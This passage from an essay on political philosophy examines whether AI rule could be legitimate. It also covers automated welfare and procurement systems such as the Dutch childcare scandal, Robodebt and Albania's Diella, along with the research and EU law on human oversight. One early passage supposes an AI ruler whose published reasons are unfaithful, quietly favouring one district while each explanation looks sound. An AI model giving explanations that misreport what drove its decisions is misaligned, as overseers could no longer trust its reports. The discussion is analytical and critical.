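When Danaher wrote, even programmers often couldn't explain why their machine-learning systems had produced a particular output. Language models now write out reasons for almost anything on request. An AI ruler built on one could order the basins, publicly disclose that it had counted each euro lost in the villages as 1.6 euros lost in the capital, and give its reasons for choosing that figure. Residents could then dispute the weighting, which many planning documents don't let them do.

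Some writers never accepted that opacity was inevitable. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replied to Danaher that many systems use fairly simple methods, such as decision trees. It added that the problem may be overestimated even for complex systems, because there are promising ways to explain individual outputs. Bryson (2026), in *Posts in 2026*, calls it a myth that AI is necessarily opaque. People design both governments and AI systems, so they can require that both be designed to be transparent.

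But a clear explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what actually produced the decision. The system might have chosen the basins because its training texts contained a lot of sympathetic writing about villages, and then composed a respectable argument about what a euro is worth to the poor. Engineers could check by running it again with village incomes raised to the level of the capital's. If it still chose the basins, poverty didn't decide the matter. Such tests detect only the factors that someone thinks to vary. Engineers could also look inside the system, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that current methods extract individual features of a model and don't explain its decisions.

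Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, and for a single decision this may not matter much. If the published case for the basins is sound, it's sound whatever led the system to write it. Faithfulness matters more over many decisions, because a system that could write a good case for either side of every close decision might favour one district for years while each explanation looked sound on its own.

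Even faithful explanations can leave people dependent on others. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines two ways of explaining algorithms to the public: disclosing how the system works, and offering counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed a decision. She argues that both create problematic relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts, although their supporters promise to empower individuals. For example, a family might learn that it would have kept its housing benefit if it had moved less often. It could then avoid moving, but it would be no closer to knowing whether the rule was fair or how to get rid of it.

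Faithful plain-language explanations therefore weaken the part of the second premise about understanding, but they do much less to enable participation. An AI ruler could interview every resident about the flood schemes, which no council has time to do. But a resident who failed to persuade it would have no other recourse, whereas residents can campaign to replace a council that rejects their arguments.

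### Can an algorithm violate anyone's rights?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies the problem. He says opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of obligations and of the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be constrained by those obligations and rights in the relevant sense. If so, the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force, and anyone who considers rule by algorithm illegitimate needs a new argument.

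*The contractual vacuum* recounts a Dutch case that fits the first half of this well. The District Court of The Hague held that an algorithmic framework for detecting welfare fraud violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because its interference with private life was not transparent or foreseeable enough. Opacity mattered here because it affected the right to private life, which a secret algorithm for scheduling street cleaning would not have done.

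The second half of Volkov's argument is harder to test on this case, because the court could hold the government behind the software responsible. Under AI rule, the ruler itself might run the same program, flag the same families and stop their benefits. If it has no obligations, it would have breached none. Yet the families would be no better off, because they still couldn't find out why they were under suspicion or contest it.

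The comparison with a river also makes AI rule harder to defend on these grounds, because legitimacy is a right to bind people and nobody is obliged to obey a river. If an AI system is so unlike a person that it can't owe anyone reasons, we need to explain how it could be entitled to obedience. It might get that entitlement from the people who installed it, but those people have obligations, and so does the official who stops the payments. If they can't tell a family why its benefit has ended, they may be violating the family's rights. Opacity would then matter for the reason Volkov gives, but the wrongdoers would be humans.

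Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that opacity is a defect even in an accurate system. People can't form the beliefs that make authority rightful without access to the system's reasons or a credible substitute for them. This argument applies whether or not the ruler has duties, but it depends on what people believe, which brings it close to Weber's descriptive sense of legitimacy. The residents of the province might believe in their ruler after ten good years without understanding it.

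If Volkov is right, opacity alone would be a weak objection to AI rule, and even modestly better results could justify handing power to AI unless another objection succeeds.

### What a people achieves together

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) offers an objection that does not depend on opacity. He first argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule. The objection from equality may be one of these, if Lechterman is right that obeying a machine places no citizen below another.

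Second, Donahue argues that every form of epistocracy, including this one, gives a people too little opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a body, not its individual members, who could still be brave or generous under AI rule. If the capital's residents had voted for the basins, accepting a risk to their own homes to protect poorer villages, they would have done something together that their grandchildren could be proud of. When the AI orders the basins, the villages stay just as dry, but the residents have no such shared achievement because they have only complied.

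One trouble with this objection is that other people may suffer while the majority works toward the achievement. Suppose a majority would need thirty years to repeal an unjust law that the AI would repeal tomorrow. The law's victims would live under it for those thirty years, and they could reasonably reply that letting their neighbours earn credit for the repeal doesn't justify the delay. The objection is therefore weak where AI rule would end a grave injustice that the people would otherwise leave in place, and stronger where the people would govern tolerably well by themselves.

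A supporter of AI rule might also say that creating a just ruler and handing power to it would be the greatest collective achievement. That may be true for the generation that did it, but later generations would have little chance to add to it, except through voluntary movements with no power to make law.

Donahue asks only for adequate opportunity, which doesn't require a vote on everything. An AI system could run the reservoirs and choose which tax returns to audit without depriving the people of the province of much they could take pride in. So a small improvement could be enough to justify the first handovers, but the improvement needed would rise steeply as fewer important questions remained for the people to answer. In the example of the hundred decisions, making four of them better might easily justify giving up the eighty or so that are technical, but not the few that determine what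 kind of place the province is.

### Decisions that people have authorised

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, compares AI rule with another alternative to elections. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected parliaments with single-issue legislatures of about 300 people, chosen by lottery for three-year terms. He argues that they would respond better to public opinion and govern better than politicians, partly because bribing them would be a poor investment. Slater accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that if only responsiveness and good government mattered, a sufficiently good AI would be better still. It could register changes in everyone's views at any time and wouldn't need years to learn about farming or defence. He calls this AI Landru, after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*.

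Slater says Landru lacks authorisation. If an assistant orders new furniture without asking, the employer can fairly feel wronged, even if she would have requested the same furniture the next day. Slater connects authorisation to autonomy, which the philosopher Ben Colburn defines as deciding what is valuable and living by that decision in a way that makes you responsible for the shape of your life. Slater extends this idea to groups, arguing that a people is autonomous only if important policies are attributable to it. It can't be responsible for policies if it knows nothing about them or the reasons for them. If Landru's reasoning is a black box, the public can't authorise its decisions, however good they are.

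Slater wants AI to be explainable and the public to have some say over the policies it proposes. He thinks the explanations need not be simple enough for everyone, because some citizens can explain them to others. Danaher disagrees because he fears that depending on such interpreters leads back to epistocracy. Slater's position seems more workable, provided there are many interpreters who compete with one another and don't all work for the government.

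The argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that a people can make decisions of its own, which Slater defends mainly by observing that we talk this way, for example when we say the UK voted the Tories out in 2024. A villager who opposed the walls and lost may not feel that she authorised them just because her province did. Second, Slater counts electing representatives as a form of authorisation, even though voters know very little about most of what their governments do. His standard therefore can't be very demanding, and an AI system that explained itself well might come closer to meeting it than many ministers do.

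The gain needed to excuse a missing authorisation depends on how much the decision shapes the lives of those affected. In the assistant example, the employer may soon stop minding about the furniture if the assistant has excellent taste, but she would mind much more if he sold her house, even at a very good price. Moving a village to make room for a basin is closer to selling the house.

### Living in a world someone else made

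In a variation on Slater's example, the employer has told the assistant in advance to decide a wide range of important matters for her. The assistant no longer wrongs her by doing so, but she may still feel that something is missing. The argument from alienation, which Lechterman treats as a reply based on self-determination, is that something is also missing when people live under laws they did not make, because they could reasonably feel like strangers in their own society.

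People already live with much that they had no hand in making, including their language and most of the laws in force when they were born. A democrat can answer that citizens are free to change those laws, so keeping them is partly the citizens' own choice. But in a province of two million voters, each person's share in that choice is tiny. Many people may also feel that they have shaped the world more through their work, families or neighbourhoods than through anything the government does.

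One reason to give this argument less weight than Donahue's objection is that alienation mostly harms the people who feel it, so they are well placed to say what they would accept in exchange. A family whose kitchen has flooded four times might gladly feel a little more alienated from the political order if its house stayed dry. Someone whom the present government already serves well has less to gain and would need a much larger improvement to accept the same trade. However, people who have never governed themselves might not notice what they lack, so their contentment under AI rule would be weak evidence that they lacked nothing.

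### Voting for AI rule

If AI rule lacks authorisation, perhaps the people could grant it in a referendum. Slater imagines how this might happen. Politicians adopt Landru's proposals for so long that they become expensive intermediaries. Then a politician departs from Landru's guidance, with bad consequences, and outraged citizens vote to defer to Landru automatically from then on.

Such a vote would not mean that everyone had consented. Those who voted against would be bound only if the majority had the right to bind them, and it's doubtful that this right extends so far. People who lose an ordinary vote keep their equal share of power and the chance to reverse the result next time. A majority that abolished all later votes would take both away from them.

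Voters would also have to know what they were agreeing to. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against replacing voting with even a highly sophisticated AI process, partly because legitimacy is rooted in informed consent. People can give that consent without understanding how a system works, as patients do with anaesthetics, if they know that it works. Under Raz's theory of authority, people can similarly rely on a ruler's track record, but Rost points out that they must be able to judge it independently. Residents can judge whether the villages stayed dry, but they would find it harder to judge whether the system had been fair to the capital. They would find it hardest to consent to its answers to questions nobody has raised yet, since, unlike a patient agreeing to one operation, they would be agreeing to all of its future decisions.

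Repeated votes would address some of these worries. Slater considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He doesn't say how often would be enough, but he holds that authorisation must be regular because autonomy depends on how a life or a society goes over a long period. Fifty years looks far too long, since a resident who turned eighteen the year after one vote would be sixty-seven at the next.

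The residents would authorise an AI government about as fully as they now authorise a party if they had a vote every four years, published reasons and a real alternative on the ballot. They would still write few of their own laws, so the objections from alienation and moral achievement would still partly apply. But this would no longer be AI rule in the full sense, because the residents could dismiss the system and so would have the final say. No referendum could make a permanent handover legitimate, because that would need the consent of people who have not been born.

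## Automated decisions in public administration

Many countries have automated smaller decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit, who owes the state money, or whose application an official should check, though none has given an AI system the final say over its laws. When two of these systems went badly wrong, in the Netherlands and Australia, official inquiries questioned the people responsible under oath. As a result, we know much more about who did what than we usually do with government software.

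### Who has to answer

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that explains every decision but never has to change one isn't accountable in this sense.

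Automation can break this relationship even if everyone is honest. Suppose the river province buys software to detect false flood claims, and it wrongly flags a farmer's claim. The official who signed the rejection says he relied on the software. The company that made it says the software only estimates probabilities and the official should have checked. Both have a point, and the farmer has nobody to hold to account. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a similar problem with machines that learn, whose makers can't fully predict what they will do. In public administration, somebody often could have predicted the error, but the agency had divided the work among so many people that nobody was responsible for doing so.

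### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps working parents pay for childcare. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and corrects the amount later, so mistakes and repayments are common. In 2013 the press reported that Bulgarian gangs were collecting Dutch benefits for people who didn't live in the country, and politicians demanded tougher checks.

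The tax authority used a model that scored applications by their risk of containing errors. The model had learned from earlier applications, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that an official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why a score was high, and so had very little information to guide the review.

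A separate fraud team used a cruder method. If it suspected a childminding agency, it could stop benefits for all the parents who used that agency before anyone had examined their individual files. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on one such case involving 232 families.

The rule that ruined people had nothing to do with software. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share often had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and lacked receipts for €300 could owe €12,000. The authority also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them an affordable payment plan. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but people had chosen the penalty. Removing all bias from the model would have spread the penalties more evenly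 across the population without making them less severe.

Several people and institutions could have stopped this. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly in the case of the 232 families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act. The Ombudsman recommended compensation that August. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it read the law more leniently, which it could have done earlier. In its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself, which had passed a law that made little allowance for hardship.

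Parliament got explanations and passed judgement, but hardly any individual suffered lasting consequences. The government resigned in January 2021. Two months later the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election, and he went on to lead the next government. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, which one public body paid to another with taxpayers' money. The state offered each affected parent at least €30,000 and has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation in 2024.

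### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning and hardly any statistics. The welfare agency had the earnings people reported each fortnight, and the tax office had their earnings for the year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Averaging annual income across fortnights works for people with steady pay. But suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. It would then calculate that she had A$13,000 in unreported income and owed money. She would have to disprove the debt with payslips that might be years old.

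Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancy cases a year by hand. By late 2016, the agency was starting about 20,000 a week. If a proper review took one hour, that many cases would need more than 500 full-time reviewers, and most of the expected savings came from not employing them.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement with victims in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the government that set up the inquiry, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission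 report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law, but the scheme went to Cabinet the following year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted a section of its report to the checks that might have ended the scheme but did not, including the government's lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner.

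The tribunal's failure is the most instructive because many of its decisions correctly rejected income averaging while the scheme was running, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The agency could cancel the debt, decline to appeal, and keep sending letters to everyone else. People could keep winning without the policy coming before a court. That changed only in 2019, when Deanna Amato sued in the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

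Deciding who was responsible took much longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate and changed its decision only after its own inspector criticised it. The anti-corruption commission reported in March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet submission. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that one of the two, a manager named Mark Withnell, intentionally misled officials of another department while the submission was being prepared. But according to Michael West Media's *Grossly disappointing*, the commission saw too little admissible evidence to prove that either of them had committed an offence.

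Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, was among the four. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask the obvious question of whether the scheme needed new legislation. The anti-corruption commission attributed his mistake to failings in the departments rather than to a computer, and he welcomed its conclusion that "ministers must be able to rely on the accuracy of the advice". No official had checked the letters sent to the victims. The public paid for the refunds, A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement, and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025.

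### Albania's virtual minister

Automation spread through benefits offices in the Netherlands and Australia with little attention at first, but Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, publicized his government's use of AI from the start. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services. That September, Rama presented it as a minister that would manage and award all public tenders, in which private companies bid for government contracts, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025). He promised tenders that were "100% free of corruption", as Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported. Taken literally, this meant AI rule in one area of government, with no human involved in the decisions.

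The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, the Tirana Times (2025) reported. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament still asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution.

The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. It held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that using AI cannot change who is accountable for them, according to its announcement, reproduced in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). But it found no basis for reviewing the decrees, because their wording affected only the prime minister, the members of parliament were not a party to any conflict over powers, and there was no actual official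 whose appointment it could examine. Its full reasoning, published in November, describes Diella as an AI platform and not an official, according to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). The opposition lost the case but obtained a useful principle, that a government can't escape responsibility for a contract by attributing the award to software.

By then the agency that built Diella was itself under investigation for corruption. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed the chatbot with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker, a journalist writing for a Swiss newspaper. In December 2025 prosecutors placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind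 Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by a network of reporters. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and money.

These are still accusations. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. On 3 November the former director was still under investigation, banned from travelling and required to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

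Even if a court acquits everyone, the affair exposes a gap in Rama's original argument, because companies could still bribe the people who build Diella or write the tenders. If an official writes a ministry's specification for pumps so that only one company's pump qualifies, an incorruptible system that scores the bids exactly as instructed will award that company the contract. The award will also look more honest than if an official had signed it.

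Rama's description of Diella's role has varied. Around 10 November 2026, he told a forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later, he presented a new model of centralised purchasing at an event that Kalemi (2026) covered for the public broadcaster in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he stressed there that technology would support every step of the process but people would still make the decisions.

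In the same speech he said that Diella would oversee drafting technical specifications, calculating price ceilings and evaluating bids. It would also collect each company's paperwork from more than 40 public registers. If software does all that, the official who signs may have little left to decide. But most of this was still a plan. Fourteen months after promising that Diella would award every tender, Rama said the government was ready to start building the electronic procurement system.

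His own figures also suggest that Albania needed an AI minister less than he once implied. He said that contracts negotiated directly, without prior public notice, fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the last full year. If that is right, most of the improvement came from ordinary rules and officials, before Diella had any part in procurement.

### Automation that helped

A history based on inquiries will make automation look worse than it is, because inquiries investigate disasters. Careful evaluations of some systems have found good results, including one directly relevant to corruption.

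India has a programme that pays rural households for work on public projects. Local officials used to receive money in advance and account for it later, which made it easy to invent workers and keep their wages. In the state of Bihar, researchers tested a reform under which money moved only after officials entered the workers' details and the amounts due into an electronic system. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2020) reports that spending fell by 24 percent, yet an independent household survey found no change in how much people worked or what they were paid, which suggests that the savings came from reduced theft. The official database also contained fewer fake households, and the personal wealth of programme officials fell by 10 percent. However, payments to workers became slower. The system did not use AI. It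 reduced theft by creating a record that others could compare with reality, which strengthened accountability instead of replacing it.

A system in Togo came closer to making decisions about people by itself. When the pandemic began in 2020, the government wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of them. Researchers trained one model on satellite images to find the poorest districts and another on mobile phone records to estimate who in those districts was living on less than US$1.25 a day. The government and a charity then sent the money by phone. *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the alternatives the government was considering, which selected people by where they lived.

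The phone method would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more people than a complete social register, which Togo didn't have. It also missed poor people without phones. But its errors did less harm than Robodebt's. A family wrongly excluded was no worse off than before the scheme, and didn't have to prove anything to keep what it already had. An agency that recovers debts with the same error rate does far more damage, since people have usually spent the money and may not have kept the records.

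### Does a human reviewer help?

After a scandal over an automated system, the usual proposal is to have a person check its decisions. Danaher doubted that reviewers could check much if nobody could interpret the system. Experimental results are more mixed and depend on what the reviewer knows.

Early evidence on automation bias was discouraging. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65 percent of its users took it, even though other instruments in front of them contradicted the advice.

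*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided whether a school should renew teachers' contracts. Some received a prediction of each teacher's performance from an algorithm, and others received the same prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, both in two samples of citizens (605 and 904 people) and among 1,345 civil servants. They may still have deferred too much to both.

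In the second experiment, citizens followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a teacher's ethnic group, regardless of who or what gave the advice. A reviewer with that tendency would correct an algorithm's errors about some people and accept its errors about others. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

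Outside experiments, officials often have the power to overrule a system but rarely use it. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz (2015) found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that clerks changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. The profiles might have been very good, or clerks might have accepted them because a busy clerk can approve a profile in a second, while changing it takes time and invites questions from a supervisor.

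Overriding algorithms more often would not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied US judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and who can reject an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the study compared judges who see similar cases but release defendants at different rates. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events.

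A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided strong evidence in favour of human reviewers. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score that helps them decide whether to investigate, and for a time some of the scores shown were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. They found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history.

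That is a much better position than that of the Dutch tax officials, who had a high score and no reasons for it. Reviewers seem to be useful when they have their own evidence and time to consider it, though even then some are much better than others. A rule that only requires a human signature does not guarantee any of these conditions.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. He argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them, yet governments use the promise of oversight to justify adopting systems that would otherwise look too risky. In his view, the policies can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems without fixing them. They also shift the blame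 to frontline officials, who had the least influence over the systems' design.

The Allegheny results suggest that Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. But his argument doesn't depend on the claim being true everywhere, because agencies seldom know whether their own reviewers can catch errors, and a government that relies on them without checking puts the people it decides about at risk. Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof, requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Its plans would then need democratic review before it could go ahead.

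Agencies could produce some of that evidence cheaply by slipping cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services test their screeners in a similar way, with fake weapons. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the agency can't honestly claim that the reviewers protect anyone.

### The law in force

European law relies heavily on human review, although it has become more demanding in recent years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate a decision that is necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest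 the result. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions, and public authorities will usually rely on such a law. In those cases the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, so the protection people get depends largely on what national parliaments write.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could once avoid it by adding a human who approved everything. The EU Court of Justice made this harder with its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a benefits office might not escape Article 22 by having an official sign off on a risk model's output. The ruling leaves open how heavily an agency must rely on a score for the rule to apply, and whether merely selecting somebody for investigation affects them significantly.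 In another credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges makers of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules answer part of Green's criticism, but they don't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them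 to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and most other high-risk uses. For many systems that public authorities already use, the deadline is August 2030.

The Act would probably not have stopped Robodebt even if Australia had been in the EU. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, but not software that only executes rules written by people, such as dividing by 26. Article 22 of the GDPR would have been the better protection because it applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

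Neither law fits Diella well. Albania isn't yet a member of the EU, public procurement isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the GDPR protects people, not companies. A construction firm that loses a tender because of Diella's evaluation would have to rely on ordinary procurement law, which lets it challenge the authority that awarded the contract. If Rama keeps to his statement of November 2026, that authority will at least have an official who made the decision and can be asked to explain it.

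## People set the goals, AI and experts choose the means

Ministers wanted Robodebt to save money and left the method to officials and software. Supporters of technocracy propose a better version of this division of labour for most of government. But choosing the means to a goal often involves further choices about values.

### The magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give it goals and constraints, and it produces policies. In rigorous tests, these policies achieve the goals much better than human experts' policies, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how the box reaches its answers, even in hindsight.

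The box stands in for a future AI system, which lets Sætra ask whether people should use such a system without arguing about how well it would work. His case runs:

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. Society should implement the policies that do best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.
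4. So AI should have the power to find and enact policies.

The conclusion goes further than the premises support. The third premise covers only certain areas, and, as with AI rule, people could get much of the benefit by treating the box as an adviser.

Sætra considers five objections to his technocracy, including Aristotle's idea that people need political activity to flourish and the concern that people won't accept a government they have no part in. He answers both largely by arguing that few people help to make policy now, and that under his technocracy everyone could still debate fundamental values, which may be easier to follow than the details of a tax bill. People could also help design the system. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which the public helped design an algorithm for delivering donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought it was fairer.

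One objection is that machines can't be moral, and so shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. He replies that this reasoning would rule out even brake assistance in cars. He thinks what matters is whether a person is answerable for the decision.

He is also not very worried about the AI's reasoning being opaque, since politicians don't follow their economists' reasoning either and can judge a policy by its results. Judging by results works best for decisions that come up often and show results quickly, such as the timing of traffic lights. A flood scheme may take decades to show whether it works. Results also show only how well the system met the goals that people thought to give it. If the province asked only for less flood damage, the system might clear the villages and still be judged a success.

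Sætra has more trouble with accountability. He concedes that politicians couldn't answer for an AI technocrat as they do for civil servants, because they wouldn't control it in the same way. He suggests making its producers legally responsible or creating a human council to supervise it. But he accepts that few people can scrutinise such a system. A council without that ability would be no better placed than the Dutch officials who reviewed the tax authority's risk scores.

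He therefore defends AI technocracy only if people keep democratic control of their society's values and direction and have real ways to take part. They must also be able to supervise the system, intervene and scale it back, since it may fail when circumstances change, as many models trained on normal behaviour did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### What a life is worth in euros

Most of these replies depend on people controlling the goals, and one of Sætra's examples suggests how hard that is. He says AI could probably improve speed limits if the objective is to optimise traffic flow while minimising casualties. Past some point, though, faster traffic kills more people, so somebody has to decide how many saved hours justify a death.

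The flood case has the same structure. Suppose an AI system makes a fuller forecast of what each scheme would achieve over ten years. The basins would avert 12 expected deaths and €200 million of damage, and the walls 8 expected deaths and €320 million. Everyone trusts these forecasts, and the council has told the system to "protect lives and property".

To compare the schemes, the system needs a monetary value for each death averted. If that value is *v* million euros, the basins are worth 12*v* + 200 and the walls 8*v* + 320.

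| Value of averting one death | Basins | Walls | Better scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €320 million | €400 million | Walls |
| €30 million | €560 million | €560 million | Tie |
| €40 million | €680 million | €640 million | Basins |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so whoever picks the figure decides which scheme the province builds. The council's instruction left that choice to the system.

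If the council named a single goal, such as the fewest deaths, it would still be setting weights, because it would give everything else a weight of zero. The basins would win under that goal, but they would also win if they saved only one more life than the walls and allowed €10 billion more damage, which few councillors would accept.

### Values laundering

Values laundering means hiding value choices inside technical ones. For example, the value placed on an averted death might appear deep in an appendix as a "standard parameter", while the council sees only a recommendation to build the walls.

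This can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers need a figure to finish the calculation and may take one from an old manual. A machine-learning system may learn one from past decisions without anybody writing it down. Sætra accepts that such systems reflect their creators' values, and that most creators have clear profit goals. Politicians can benefit too, because it is safer to tell the villages that the model chose the walls than to tell them how much weight their lives were given.

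Other settings can have the same effect. Planners usually apply a discount rate, which makes future benefits count for less than present ones. At 1.5 percent a year, preventing €100 million of damage fifty years from now counts as about €48 million today, compared with about €9 million at 5 percent. The rate partly reflects what people think they owe the next generation, even though it looks like a matter for economists.

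The system could leave the choice to the council by reporting that the basins are better if averting a death is worth more than €30 million, and that the walls are better otherwise. Councillors would only have to decide whether averting a death is worth more than that, and voters could hold them to their answer. This seems a much better use of AI than asking it for a verdict. It becomes harder with more goals, because with ten there is no single threshold to report, and somebody has to choose which trade-offs to show. Councillors may also discover what they value only when they see what they would have to give up for it, so they would need to go back and forth between goals and options instead of setting the goals once.

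### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

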